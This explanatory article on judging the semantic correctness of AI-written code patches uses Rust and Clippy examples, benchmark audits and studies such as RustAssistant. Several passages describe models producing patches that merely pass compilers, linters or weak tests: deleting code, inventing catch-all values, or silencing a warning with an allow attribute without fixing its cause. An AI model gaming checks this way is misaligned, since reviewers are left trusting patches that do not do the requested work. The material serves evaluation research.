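# Evaluating the semantic correctness of AI-generated code patches

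## What it means for a patch to be semantically correct

A patch is a set of edits to a program's source code, proposed as one change. People write patches, and increasingly AI systems do too. A language model receives the code with a bug report or a list of warnings and returns the edits, and someone then has to decide whether to accept them. A patch is semantically correct if the patched program meets its requirement on every input it should accept. "Semantic" refers to the program's runtime behaviour, including its outputs, errors, side effects and whether it terminates, not how the source code reads.

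A small Rust function for a shop shows the parts involved:

```rust
/// Shipping costs 5. Orders of 50 or more ship free.
pub fn shipping(total: u32) -> u32 {
    if total > 50 {
        return 0;
    }
    return 5;
}

#[test]
fn small_order_pays() {
    assert_eq!(shipping(10), 5);
}

#[test]
fn order_of_fifty_ships_free() {
    assert_eq!(shipping(50), 0);
}
```

The code violates the requirement in the comment at the top by charging for shipping on an order of exactly 50. The compiler, which translates source code into an executable program, still accepts the function because it doesn't check the shipping rule. Its type checker rejects code that uses the wrong kind of value, such as text where the function promises a `u32` (a whole number, zero or above). Rust's type checker also includes a borrow checker, which tracks the ownership of each value and so prevents memory-safety errors and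 data races, as *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (Deligiannis and Mehrotra, 2023) explains.

A linter reads source code without running it and reports suspicious or unidiomatic patterns. Clippy, the linter for Rust, flags the last `return` because a Rust function returns its final expression without that keyword. The two short functions at the bottom are tests. Each runs `shipping` on one input and compares the result with a value a person wrote. That value is the test's oracle, which is the general term for whatever determines the correct outcome. A second program, a formal specification or a human reviewer can also serve as an oracle.

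Evaluators may claim that a patch compiles, that it is lint-clean (the linter gives no warnings under a stated configuration), that it is plausible (it passes a stated set of tests), or that it is correct. Each claim implies more about the patch's behaviour than the one before. Here are four attempts to fix the shipping bug.

| Patch | Compiles | Lint-clean | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
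| Return `"free"` instead of `0` | no | – | – | no |
| Change `>` to `==`; write `5` for `return 5;` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Change `>` to `>=`; keep `return 5;` | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Change `>` to `>=`; write `5` for `return 5;` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The patch with `==` passes both tests, but an order of 80, which used to ship free, now costs 5 to ship. The patch that keeps `return 5;` is correct but still triggers a linter warning, so the four claims do not strictly build on one another.

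Claims that a patch compiles, passes a linter, is plausible or is correct rest on different kinds of evidence. A compiler analyzes the program text, so its result holds for every run but covers only a narrow class of faults. A clean linter report means that no listed pattern matched. Plausibility comes from running the program a finite number of times and is always relative to one test suite. If the suite gained a test for an order of 80, the `==` patch would no longer be plausible. Correctness concerns all inputs, so the evidence for it is either a proof or an argument built from tests, comparisons and reading the code.

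Projects seldom write down their requirements in full, so researchers usually judge patches against the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers made. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automated patch assessment, defines a correct patch as a plausible one that is semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix. Patches should be compared by behaviour, because requiring matching text would be far too strict. In the example, `total > 49` behaves exactly like `total >= 50`. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in text from the developers' version, some because they changed a different place in the code. Even behavioural equivalence can be too strict, because a developer's fix contains incidental choices that the requirement doesn't specify. Although the reference patch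 is good evidence of the requirement, it can also be wrong.

### Preserving behaviour and changing it

Writing `5` for `return 5;` should leave the program doing exactly what it did before. The same goes for other lint fixes and for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering its function. If P is the old program, P′ the patched one and D the set of inputs the program should accept, the condition is

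P′(x) = P(x) for every x in D.

When a patch is meant to preserve behavior, as a lint fix is, the old program is the oracle. It supplies an expected result for any input an evaluator can generate, without anyone having to consult the requirement. A bug in the shipping rule makes the old program return 5 for an order of 50, but the program should still return 5 after a lint fix. An unannounced repair to the rule would be a change that the reviewers were not asked to consider.

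A bug fix must change the program's behaviour on some set of inputs F and preserve it on all others. Inside F, the new result must satisfy the requirement, which may permit more than one answer. In the example, F contains only the number 50, and the `==` patch handles 50 correctly but breaks every order above it. The old program's output can be used to check the patch outside F, but it is wrong inside F. Which inputs belong to F can't be determined from the code alone, so that information has to come from the comment, the bug report or a person.

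A bug fix therefore needs two kinds of test. A reproduction test, like the one for an order of 50, fails before the fix and should pass after it. A regression test, like the one for an order of 10, covers behaviour that should stay the same. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the two results separately, and UnsatGuided, one of the techniques they review, shows why. It gives a program-repair tool automatically generated tests as extra constraints. With those tests, the tool introduced fewer regressions in 16 of the 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in only two cases and got worse in two. Assertions copied from a buggy program's behaviour pass only if that behaviour stays the same, even where it is wrong.

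Code that does not compile is an even harder case, because there is no P to preserve. Deleting the line that causes the error often makes the code compile, but the result may be nothing like the program its author intended. Deligiannis and Mehrotra, whose tool RustAssistant uses a language model to fix Rust compilation errors, describe compiling as an objective criterion and preserving the intended semantics as a subjective one that needs outside judgement.

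### What a test result can establish

A claim that a patch is semantically correct covers every input, so a single wrong result refutes it. Passing tests show only that the patch is correct on the inputs tried. A computer can run a function as small as `shipping` on every input, because its argument has only about 4.3 billion possible values. With a second argument of the same type, there would be 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take about 585 years to run at a billion per second. Most real programs also read files, keep state and exchange data with other programs, so their behavior depends on more than their arguments. Even when every input can be run, each result still needs an oracle to determine whether it is correct.

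A false accept occurs when a check passes an incorrect patch, as the two shipping tests do with `==`, and a false reject when it fails a correct one. Because false rejects happen, a failing test refutes a patch only if the expected value follows from the requirement and the test ran properly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a false reject involving pylint, a linter for Python. A user had asked for one of pylint's tools to read type hints. The developers' fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The request never mentions that function, so patches that solved the problem without it failed before any assertion ran.

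False accepts are harder to find because they look like successes. The pylint case comes from an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and an audit that starts from failures is likely to miss false accepts, though it is well suited to finding false rejects. OpenAI's later audit of a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, addressed both errors. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found overly strict tests as well as tests that covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers picked low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for a review led by AI agents, the widest disagreement between the two.

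Adding tests can reduce the number of wrong patches accepted, but not the number of valid patches rejected. Wu and colleagues point out that, for the same set of patches, a larger suite in which every test must pass can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. Some of the newly rejected patches will be wrong, but others may be valid alternatives that fail an over-specific assertion. When the evidence does not settle whether a patch is correct, an evaluator can record an uncertain verdict, which is more informative than a forced pass or fail.

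### How evaluators came to separate plausible from correct

The distinction between plausible and correct patches dates from 2015, when automated repair meant search programs that edited code until its tests passed. GenProg, the best known of them, was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long et al., 2015) re-ran the 414 patches behind that figure and found only 110 plausible. The other 304 gave wrong output on inputs from the suite used to validate them. They had been accepted largely because many test scripts didn't check the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0. Five patches were correct, and they covered two of the 105 defects. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting a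 piece of functionality or returning early. In one libtiff defect, a check against integer overflow fired when it should not have. One test exposed this and no test needed the check to work, so the patches removed it and reopened a known security hole. The paper also introduced Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, which found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg. When GenProg was given repaired scripts and tests that exposed its earlier mistakes, it produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After two further tests were added, it produced none.

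In the same year Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, borrowed a method from machine learning, building each patch with one set of tests and grading it with another. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from students' homework. Each program had one suite that the instructor had written from the assignment and a second, largely generated by a tool, that exercised every branch of a model solution. GenProg's patches had to pass all of the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out second suite. A patch that passes the tests used to build it but fails others is overfitted, and a single valid failure is enough to make it incorrect. Suites with higher coverage gave better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, however, repair was more likely to break held-out behaviour than to fix it. The students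 overfitted too, and the tools did no worse, so overfitting comes at least partly from working towards a visible suite. The instructor's versions of the programs were only about 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages should not be carried over to large projects.

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, a system receives the text of a reported issue and the code from before the fix. A task counts as resolved if the patch applies and all the task's tests pass. These include at least one test that reproduces the issue and a median of 51 others that check whether existing functionality still works. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after developers, three per task, had screened out vague descriptions and unsuitable tests. OpenAI stopped reporting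 scores on it in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it flawed.

"Resolved" therefore means plausible, and whether researchers check further seems to depend on their background. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) studied 178 entries on two of the benchmark's public rankings. Several software engineering teams had inspected their passing patches by hand and reported plausible and correct fixes separately. Martinez and Franch observed no such analysis in papers written for an AI audience, and the rankings do not require it. This contrast is an impression from a handful of named papers, not a count, but it matters when comparing published rates because the same word can reflect different standards of evidence.

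Manual checking has its own weakness, because authors tend to grade their own systems. *T5APR* (2023), which presents a repair tool for several programming languages, counted a plausible patch as correct if it matched the developer's patch, matched a publicly reviewed correct patch from another tool, or seemed to its authors semantically equivalent to the developer's. One author checked for exact matches, and the author judging equivalence consulted a colleague when unsure. They also published all the generated patches so that outsiders can check the verdicts.

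## How a patch that compiles and passes the linter can still change behaviour

An evaluator usually compiles and lints a patch first, because both checks are fast and need neither tests nor a specification. AI coding systems can run the same checks and revise a patch until it passes, so many patches will already pass both before an evaluator sees them.

### What the Rust compiler guarantees

The Rust compiler checks types and requires every `match` (the construct that branches on which form a value takes) to cover all possible forms. The borrow checker's protection against memory errors and data races applies in full only to code without the `unsafe` keyword.

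Whether a compiler catches a memory error in an AI-written patch depends partly on the programming language. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on a bug in jansson, a C library for JSON data. The library freed the memory holding a piece of text and then used that text in an error message. All three models failed to fix the bug, and GPT-4o's patch still read the text after freeing it. A C compiler accepts such code, whereas the Rust compiler would reject the equivalent in safe Rust.

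The compiler checks a value's type but not the value itself, which branch runs, the order in which side effects happen or whether the program finishes. Safe Rust can still panic (stop with an error), overflow an integer, deadlock or loop forever.

### How Clippy works

Clippy is a collection of several hundred rules, which Rust programmers call lints. Each lint has a declaration that gives its category and explains what it checks, and a function that looks for a pattern in the code. Most of these functions work on the compiler's tree representation of the program, in which every expression already has a type. When the pattern matches, Clippy prints a warning and often a suggested replacement.

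The lint `unnecessary_cast` is typical. It looks for casts, written `as`, that convert a value to the type it already has. Its source code in Clippy is mostly a list of exceptions. For example, it skips some casts to types that vary by platform, because a cast that does nothing on one machine may be necessary on another.

Clippy's `correctness` lints stop the build by default, and those in `suspicious`, `style`, `complexity` and `perf` produce warnings. Lints in `pedantic`, `restriction` and `nursery` (lints still in development) stay off until a project enables them. Whether code passes without warnings therefore depends on Clippy's configuration and version. According to Clippy's *Changelog*, Rust 1.88 moved `uninlined_format_args`, a lint about the formatting of printed text, into `style` in June 2025, and Rust 1.89 moved it back to `pedantic` in August. An unedited file could start producing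 warnings and stop again within six weeks.

Each suggestion also has an applicability label, chosen by the lint's author. In the Rust documentation on docs.rs, `MachineApplicable` means that the edit is definitely what the user intended or "maintains the exact meaning of the code", and that tools should apply it automatically. `MaybeIncorrect` means that the edit may be what the user intended and should at least produce valid Rust. The command `cargo clippy --fix` applies only `MachineApplicable` edits. Even that label does not strictly guarantee unchanged behaviour, because an edit can qualify by being what the user intended without preserving the code's exact meaning.

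In practice, Clippy's maintainers use `MaybeIncorrect` more loosely than the definition suggests. In *cargo fix*, a discussion among Rust tool maintainers, Manishearth (2021) wrote that the label often marks an edit that compiles but changes the program's semantics in a way Clippy's developers think the user intended. Another maintainer, flip1995, replied that Clippy also uses it for edits that might cause new compile errors. The two cases need different handling because a tool can try an edit and undo it if it fails to compile, but successful compilation doesn't show whether the semantics changed. In January 2023 Manishearth set out a plan to split the label in two, but the `unnecessary_cast` lint still used the old one in January 2026.

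These labels offer little protection when a language model fixes the warnings. Clippy's ordinary printed warning shows the suggested code but not the label, so a model working from that text cannot use the label to separate safe suggestions from doubtful ones. If the model writes its own edit, that edit has no label.

### A suggested edit that changes the result

Issue 11882 on Clippy's public tracker, reported against a version from November 2023, shows a `MachineApplicable` edit that silently changed a program's output. The original line was

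```rust
let k: u64 = (!0_u64 as u64).overflowing_shr(1_u32).0;
```

Here `0_u64` is a zero stored in 64 bits, and `!` flips every bit. The method `overflowing_shr(1_u32)` shifts the bits one place to the right and returns a pair, from which `.0` takes the shifted number. The cast does nothing, because the value is already a `u64`, and Clippy was right to flag it. Its suggestion, however, replaced the whole of `(!0_u64 as u64)`, parentheses included, with `!0_u64`:

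```rust
let k: u64 = !0_u64.overflowing_shr(1_u32).0;
```

In Rust, a method call takes precedence over `!`, just as multiplication takes precedence over addition. Without the parentheses, the code shifts the zero first and then flips the bits.

| Expression | Equivalent grouping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `(!0_u64 as u64).overflowing_shr(1_u32).0` | `(!0_u64).overflowing_shr(1_u32).0` | 9223372036854775807 |
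| `!0_u64.overflowing_shr(1_u32).0` | `!(0_u64.overflowing_shr(1_u32).0)` | 18446744073709551615 |

For example, flipping the four-bit number 0000 gives 1111, and shifting that right by one bit gives 0111, or 7. Shifting 0000 first leaves it unchanged, and flipping it then gives 1111, or 15.

The edited line compiles without a warning, since both versions produce a `u64`. Clippy has a `precedence` lint for expressions whose grouping may be unclear, but its description covers method calls on closures (small unnamed functions) and expressions that mix arithmetic and bit operators, not a `!` in front of a method call. The line takes no input, so a single run with a check on `k` would have exposed the change.

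Issue 11882 was still open in October 2025, but Clippy no longer appears to suggest this edit. An earlier fix put braces around the replacement whenever it began with an operator such as `!` or `*`. Clippy's source code from January 2026 compares the precedence of the replacement and the surrounding expression, and adds parentheses where needed. For this line, that rule produces `(!0_u64)`, which preserves the result. The issue also describes a variant, `(!0 as u64)`, where only the cast gives the number a type. The same rule would turn it into `(!0)`, and the compiler would reject the method call that follows.

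Removing a cast to the same type can have other effects. As of July 2026, Clippy's tests for the lint include cases where such a cast helps the compiler choose between several implementations of an operation, and Clippy must leave those casts alone.

### Other ways an edit changes behaviour

Clippy's release notes for 2025 and 2026 list several more suggestions that changed a program's behaviour. People wrote and reviewed those rules, and the project tests them on many examples. A language model's edit to a particular file can go wrong in the same ways, and it has had no such vetting.

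The simplest mistake is an inverted condition. Clippy's *Changelog* for Rust 1.90 (September 2025) reports a fix to `manual_is_variant_and`, whose inverted suggestions "could lead to code with different semantics". That lint shortens tests on optional values, and an edit with the condition inverted might look like this:

```rust
// before: rejects an order if its quantity is present and zero
if quantity.map(|q| q > 0) == Some(false) { reject(); }

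// after: rejects an order if its quantity is present and above zero
if quantity.is_some_and(|q| q > 0) { reject(); }
```

Merging two nested conditions can change the result for cases that satisfy only the outer one. The lint `collapsible_match` proposes such merges. Rust 1.95 extended it to more code in April 2026, and six weeks later the release notes for Rust 1.96 in Clippy listed a fix for a case in which the suggested transformation changed runtime behaviour. Moving an inner `if` into the pattern of a `match` arm carries this risk:

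```rust
// before: a paid order with no items does nothing
match order {
    Order::Paid(n) => if n > 0 { ship(n) },
    _ => refund(),
}

// after: a paid order with no items triggers a refund
match order {
    Order::Paid(n) if n > 0 => ship(n),
    _ => refund(),
}
```

In the second version, an order that fails the test `n > 0` falls through to the next arm instead of staying in the first.

Compiler errors can prompt a bad edit too. If developers add a new shipping zone to a program, Rust rejects every `match` that lacks an arm for it. The error identifies the missing case but cannot supply the price, and a model under instructions to make the code compile may invent one:

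```rust
// before: does not compile, because Zone::Export has no arm
match zone { Zone::Local => 5, Zone::National => 8 }

// after: compiles, and exports ship free
match zone { Zone::Local => 5, Zone::National => 8, _ => 0 }
```

The catch-all pattern `_` also matches any zone that the developers add later, so the compiler will not report an error if they forget to handle it. Clippy's `wildcard_enum_match_arm` lint flags such patterns, but it is off by default.

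Some edits change only when something happens. Rust destroys a value at a fixed point, often the end of the block or statement that created it, and destroying the guard of a lock releases the lock. Removing a variable that looks redundant can move that point:

```rust
// before: releases the lock at the end of the first line
let next = queue.lock().unwrap().pop();
if let Some(job) = next { run(job); }

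// after: holds the lock until run(job) has finished
if let Some(job) = queue.lock().unwrap().pop() { run(job); }
```

If `run` needs the same lock, the second version can wait forever for a lock it already holds. Otherwise it may only slow down other threads, which an ordinary test would not detect. A related fix in Clippy for Rust 1.94 (March 2026) stops the `map_entry` lint from suggesting code that would keep a lock held across an `await`, a point where a function pauses so that other work can run.

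Timing also matters with iterators, which produce a sequence of items one at a time and only on request. An edit can change how many of the items the program ever computes:

```rust
// before: runs every job, then reports whether any failed
let failed = jobs.iter().map(|j| j.run()).fold(false, |bad, ok| bad || !ok);

// after: stops at the first job that fails
let failed = jobs.iter().map(|j| j.run()).any(|ok| !ok);
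```

Both lines give `failed` the same value, so a test that checks only the result passes, but the second line never runs the later jobs. Clippy's `unnecessary_fold` lint proposes this kind of rewrite, and since Rust 1.94 it has warned users that the rewrite changes semantics. Since Rust 1.88, `needless_collect`, a Clippy lint against building temporary lists, no longer fires when the iterator has side effects.

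Arithmetic edits tend to fail at the extremes of a type's range. A subtraction that stops at zero looks more complicated than a plain one, and a model may simplify it:

```rust
// before: gives 0 if sold is larger than stock
let left = stock.saturating_sub(sold);

// after: panics or wraps if sold is larger than stock
let left = stock - sold;
```

With Rust's default settings, a debug build panics on this overflow, while a release build wraps round to a number near 4.3 billion if the values are `u32`. Tests normally run in debug mode, so they may expose a different failure from the one users see. Replacing `items.get(i)` with `items[i]` also introduces a panic when `i` is out of bounds.

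Deleted code is easy to overlook because the patched file looks tidier. Chong and colleagues describe a request to packcc, a parser generator, for support of escaped backslashes. GPT-4o's patch also removed three unrelated cases from the same `switch` statement, which broke existing functionality. The project's tests caught this one. Clippy has had a subtler version of the problem, which its tracker lists under a label for suggestions that compile but cause unintended behaviour. The lint `question_mark` Clippy ignored statements that belong only to certain builds of the program:

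```rust
// before: in builds with the "audit" feature, records the missing user
let Some(user) = find(id) else {
    #[cfg(feature = "audit")]
    log_missing(id);
    return None;
};

// after: never records it
let user = find(id)?;
```

In a build without the audit feature, the compiler removes the logging line before the lint runs, so the two versions are equivalent. Rust 1.90 fixed this case, but compiling and linting still have the same general limitation because each run covers one configuration of the program. An evaluator has to repeat the checks for every configuration the project supports.

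It is also possible to remove a warning without touching the code that caused it. As the rustc-dev-guide, a handbook for developers of the Rust compiler, explains, users can control the level of a lint but not that of most other messages. One attribute is enough:

```rust
// before: warning, the value may not fit (if the project enables this lint)
let short_id = id as u32;

// after: no warning, and the same risk
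#[allow(clippy::cast_possible_truncation)]
let short_id = id as u32;
```

If `id` is 4,294,967,297, `short_id` is 1 in both versions. The `allow` attribute preserves behaviour, so comparing the patched program with the old one will not reveal the problem. Adding the attribute is sometimes right, because the lint can fire on code that is fine. But where the task was to fix the warning, as it is for tools like RustAssistant that repair Clippy findings, an evaluator should search the patch for new `allow` attributes and ask why each one was added.

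A real outage in 2025 came from a change of a single word. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, recounts how a language model moved a block of code from one file to another during a refactoring and turned a `break` into a `continue`. The first leaves a loop and the second starts its next round. After the move, the code that logged an error ran in an infinite loop and crashed the system. Schneier classes the incident as a failure of processing integrity. In Rust, the equivalent edit could be

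```rust
// before: logs the error and leaves the loop
Err(e) => { log(e); break; }

// after: logs the error and tries again, forever if the error persists
Err(e) => { log(e); continue; }
```

Both words are valid in that position and neither produces a value, so the code passes type checking with either one. The change is also hard to see in review. When code moves between files, an ordinary diff shows the whole block as deleted in one place and added in the other, so the altered word does not stand out. Comparing the moved block directly with the original would have revealed the change, as would a test in which the error occurred.

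### How often such patches get through

Chong and colleagues measured how far AI-written patches get through a sequence of checks. They took 212 commits (187 bug fixes and 25 small new features) from eight C projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Each commit changed a single function, and the median bug fix was four lines long. GPT-4o, Ministral3 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) each had one attempt per commit, using the source file and a prompt based on the commit message. The researchers put each resulting function into its project and ran Clang's static analyser, which looks for faults such as null pointers and unsafe casts without running the program. They then ran the project's tests where they could. Finally, two PhD students inspected the patches by hand.

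The static analyser reported 61 issues in the developers' code, 159 in GPT-4o's and 188 in Ministral3's. It reported 53 in Qwen3-Coder's, but 44 of that model's patches were empty or incomplete. A low warning count is therefore weak evidence of correctness unless the patches are also complete.

The test results look much better than the students' verdicts:

| | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
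|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on which tests could run | 143 | 117 | 98 |
| Passed the tests | 124 (86.7%) | 84 (71.8%) | 77 (78.6%) |
| Judged correct by hand, out of 212 commits | 69 | 34 | 48 |

The pass rates exclude patches that did not compile and all patches for Vsftpd, which has no test suite, but they still include many false accepts. Nine of GPT-4o's 69 correct patches were for Vsftpd, so at most 60 of the 124 that passed tests can be correct and at least 64 must be wrong. By the same subtraction, at least 54 of Ministral3's 84 passing patches and 34 of Qwen3-Coder's 77 are wrong. FFmpeg accounts for much of this. All 56 of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches that could be tested passed, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct. Many commits came without a new test for the bug or feature, so a patch that changes nothing can pass.

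Most of the wrong patches failed to make the requested change rather than visibly damaging something else. Of GPT-4o's 143 incorrect patches, the students classed 76 as wrong solutions, 29 as uncompilable because of undeclared names, 15 as empty, 14 as partial fixes and nine as deleting unrelated code. At least nine patches therefore made unwanted changes, and the true number may be higher because a wrong solution may also break something. The study does not give a rate for lint fixes, where preserving behaviour is the whole task. The best systems of late 2026 are well ahead of the three models tested and would probably score higher, but a missing test will let a wrong patch through whichever model wrote it.

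Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, looked for faults that arise between files in 336 changes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made to Python and TypeScript projects. Examples include a setting that no configuration file declares, a function that can end without returning the value it should, and a field name that differs between the code that writes it and the code that reads it. They found 67 such faults in 42 of the changes. Strict type checking detected two, and the projects' tests and two security scanners detected none.

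One of the AI-built applications that Mothukuri and Parizi examined outside the main experiment passed strict type checking even though it read four settings that its configuration never declared. In Rust, likewise, `env::var("API_KEY").unwrap()` compiles whether or not the setting exists, and panics at run time if it doesn't. A compiler also doesn't check that the code that saves data matches the code that loads it. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a patch by Claude that left out the deserialization logic, which turns stored data back into values the program can use.

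Mothukuri and Parizi's figure of 65 missed failures out of 67 includes only failures that their own detectors found, and they designed those detectors for faults that existing tools handle badly. The total leaves out any bug that the tests caught but the detectors did not, so 97% is not the share of all defects that escape ordinary checks. They also confirmed only 20 of the findings individually. For the other 47, they refined the detectors until they recognised no more false alarms.

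## One study graded three ways: RustAssistant's fixes to Rust code

Microsoft's RustAssistant illustrates how much a reported success rate depends on the check used to measure it. Deligiannis and Mehrotra described the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a 2023 preprint, and a revised paper appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2025. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

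The preprint reports three success rates of about 74%, each based on a different requirement. With one attempt per step, GPT-4 fixed 74% of a set of programs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Those fixes had to compile and pass a test. With five attempts per step, it fixed 74% of a set of GitHub commits, which only had to compile. It also removed 75% of a set of Clippy warnings, which only required that Clippy no longer report them.

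### The repair loop

RustAssistant works on one error at a time. It runs a checker (the Rust compiler or Clippy), picks an error and builds a prompt from the error message, an explanation and about 50 lines of code on either side of each relevant location. The prompt tells the model not to use `unsafe` code and asks for a changelog, which lists the original lines and their replacements with line numbers. If the original lines don't match the file, the tool rejects the changelog. It can request several answers to the same prompt, called completions, and keep the one that leaves the fewest errors. A fix often causes new errors elsewhere, for example when a function's new return type doesn't work for its callers. The tool groups these with the first error and keeps fixing them until the group is empty. If the group stops changing or reaches 100 different errors, the tool restores the earlier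 code and moves on.

This loop never runs the program, so a completion that deletes the offending line can rank as high as one that repairs it. *LLMs for safe low-level programming* (Rastogi and Deligiannis, 2025), a talk about the tool, mentions unit tests only as a further step once the code compiles.

The changelog format gives some indirect protection. When the researchers let GPT-3.5 return whole revised snippets instead, it also made changes unrelated to the error. With one completion per prompt, the tool repaired 18 of the 182 commits using whole snippets, compared with 55 using changelogs.

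### Hand-written tests

The researchers wrote the tests themselves for two of their datasets. The first dataset has 270 small programs, each of which triggers a different one of the compiler's 506 error codes. The second has 50 programs from Stack Overflow questions about memory safety and thread safety. Many of those snippets were incomplete, so the researchers also added the missing code. None of the programs compiled at the start, so the tests had to define what each program should do.

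With five completions per prompt, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Small programs, GPT-3.5 | Small programs, GPT-4 | Stack Overflow, GPT-3.5 | Stack Overflow, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled and passed its test | 199 | 250 | 25 | 36 |
| Compiled but failed its test | 17 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Did not compile | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer in an unusable format | 44 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 270 | 270 | 50 | 50 |

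Of the 264 small programs that compiled after GPT-4's fixes, 14 (5.3%) failed their test. Among the Stack Overflow programs, 7 of 43 (16%) failed, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. One GPT-4 fix, for example, replaced an invalid shift on a floating-point number with a multiplication by the wrong factor. The true share of wrong fixes is probably higher than these percentages, because each small program had only one test, which a wrong fix can pass. A test could also have rejected a valid alternative, which would make the true share lower.

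Better prompts helped mainly by getting more programs to compile. With GPT-3.5, 29 of the 270 small programs passed their test when the prompt used the simplest version of the changelog, and 199 passed with the full version. Among the programs that compiled, the share that failed their test was nearly the same, at 3 of 32 (9%) with the simplest version and 17 of 216 (8%) with the full one. With GPT-4, that share fell to about 5%.

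Extra completions did little for GPT-4 on these datasets. Going from one completion to five raised the number of small programs that compiled from 262 to 264 and the number that passed from 249 to 250. On the Stack Overflow programs, one more compiled and one fewer passed. Differences this small could easily be chance. Still, the tool chooses between completions by counting errors, so when two of them compile, it can't select the one that behaves correctly.

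### Grading the repaired commits

The third dataset is closer to everyday work. The researchers searched the histories of the 100 most widely used Rust packages and found 182 commits that did not compile, with 925 errors in total. GPT-4 with five completions fixed 846 of the errors (91%) and got 134 of the commits (73.6%) to compile. The ICSE abstract reports roughly 74% accuracy on real-world compilation errors, but that figure is the share of commits, not of individual errors.

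Several people then graded all 134 repaired commits by consensus, using four categories:

| Category | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous: there is mostly one way to fix the error | 55 | 41% |
| Matching: the fix agrees with the developers' code | 41 | 31% |
| Non-matching, but with the same runtime behaviour | 29 | 22% |
| Different runtime behaviour | 9 | 7% |

Each fix is categorised individually, and a commit takes the lowest category on the list among its fixes. A commit with six unambiguous fixes and one that changes behaviour therefore counts as changing behaviour. This rule makes sense for a reviewer, who has to accept or reject the commit as a whole, but the table doesn't show what share of individual fixes changed behaviour.

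Behaviour changed in 9 of 134 commits, or 6.7%. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from about 3.6% to 12.3%. It allows for chance in which commits the researchers found, but not for grading mistakes. A fairer success rate for the tool as a whole is 125 of 182 (69%), which counts a commit as a success only if it compiled and the graders thought it kept its behaviour.

Some of the nine were plainly wrong because GPT-4 had deleted code or rewritten unrelated functions. Others involved a `match` with a missing case, like the shipping zone without a price in the earlier example. GPT-4 fixed this kind of error correctly when the `match` only turned each case into its name, but when the `match` was more involved, its fix differed from the developer's.

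#### Fixes presumed good

The unambiguous category covers errors such as missing braces, missing type parameters and format specifiers that don't suit the value. Deligiannis and Mehrotra considered these fixes good because there is usually only one way to make them and the result compiled. "Usually" leaves some room for mistakes. Here is a function with a missing brace:

```rust
fn check_out(total: u32) {
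    if total > 100 {
        add_gift();
    send_receipt();
}
```

Every customer gets a receipt if the brace goes after `add_gift();`, but only customers who spend more than 100 get one if it goes after `send_receipt();`. Both versions compile. The type chosen for a missing type parameter can matter too, since `"300".parse::<u32>()` returns 300 while `"300".parse::<u8>()` returns an error, because a `u8` can hold at most 255.

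The 55 commits presumed correct make up 41% of the total. A grader would probably notice a misplaced brace, and most of these commits may well be fine. Excluding them leaves 79 commits with at least one fix that required a comparison or a judgement, and 9 of those (11%) changed behaviour. Among the 38 commits with at least one fix that was neither unambiguous nor a match for the developers' code, 9 (24%) changed behaviour, so a reviewer with limited time should start with those 38.

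#### Fixes that match the developers' code

Matching is stronger evidence, and some of the matching fixes were not trivial. One error concerned `compare_and_swap`, a deprecated operation that replaces a shared value only if it still equals an expected one. In simplified form, GPT-4's fix was

```rust
// before: returns the value that was there
let actual = atom.compare_and_swap(old, new, Ordering::AcqRel);

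// after: does the same with the newer operation
let actual = atom
    .compare_exchange(old, new, Ordering::AcqRel, Ordering::Acquire)
    .unwrap_or_else(|x| x);
```

The newer operation returns the previous value wrapped as either a success or a failure, and the last line extracts it in both cases. A plain `.unwrap()` would also compile but would panic if another thread had changed the value first.

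The graders compared each fix with the latest code on the project's main branch, which may differ from the code that first fixed the error. If developers have since rewritten that code for unrelated reasons, a fix identical to their original one would not match. This affects the split between matching and non-matching fixes more than it affects the count of nine, because the graders could still put a non-matching fix in the same-behaviour category.

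#### Same runtime behaviour, different interface

The 29 commits in the same-behaviour category show how narrow that standard is. In one of them, the function `remaining_capacity` was marked `const`, which lets other code call it during compilation. The compiler rejected the code because `remaining_capacity` called another function, `capacity`, that was not `const`. The developers added `const` to `capacity`, whereas GPT-4 removed `const` from `remaining_capacity`.

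Either way, the function returns the same number when the program runs, so the graders' label is accurate. But removing `const` can break other people's code:

```rust
// in a library
pub const fn slots() -> usize { 8 }

// in a program that uses the library
static SHELF: [u32; slots()] = [0; slots()];
```

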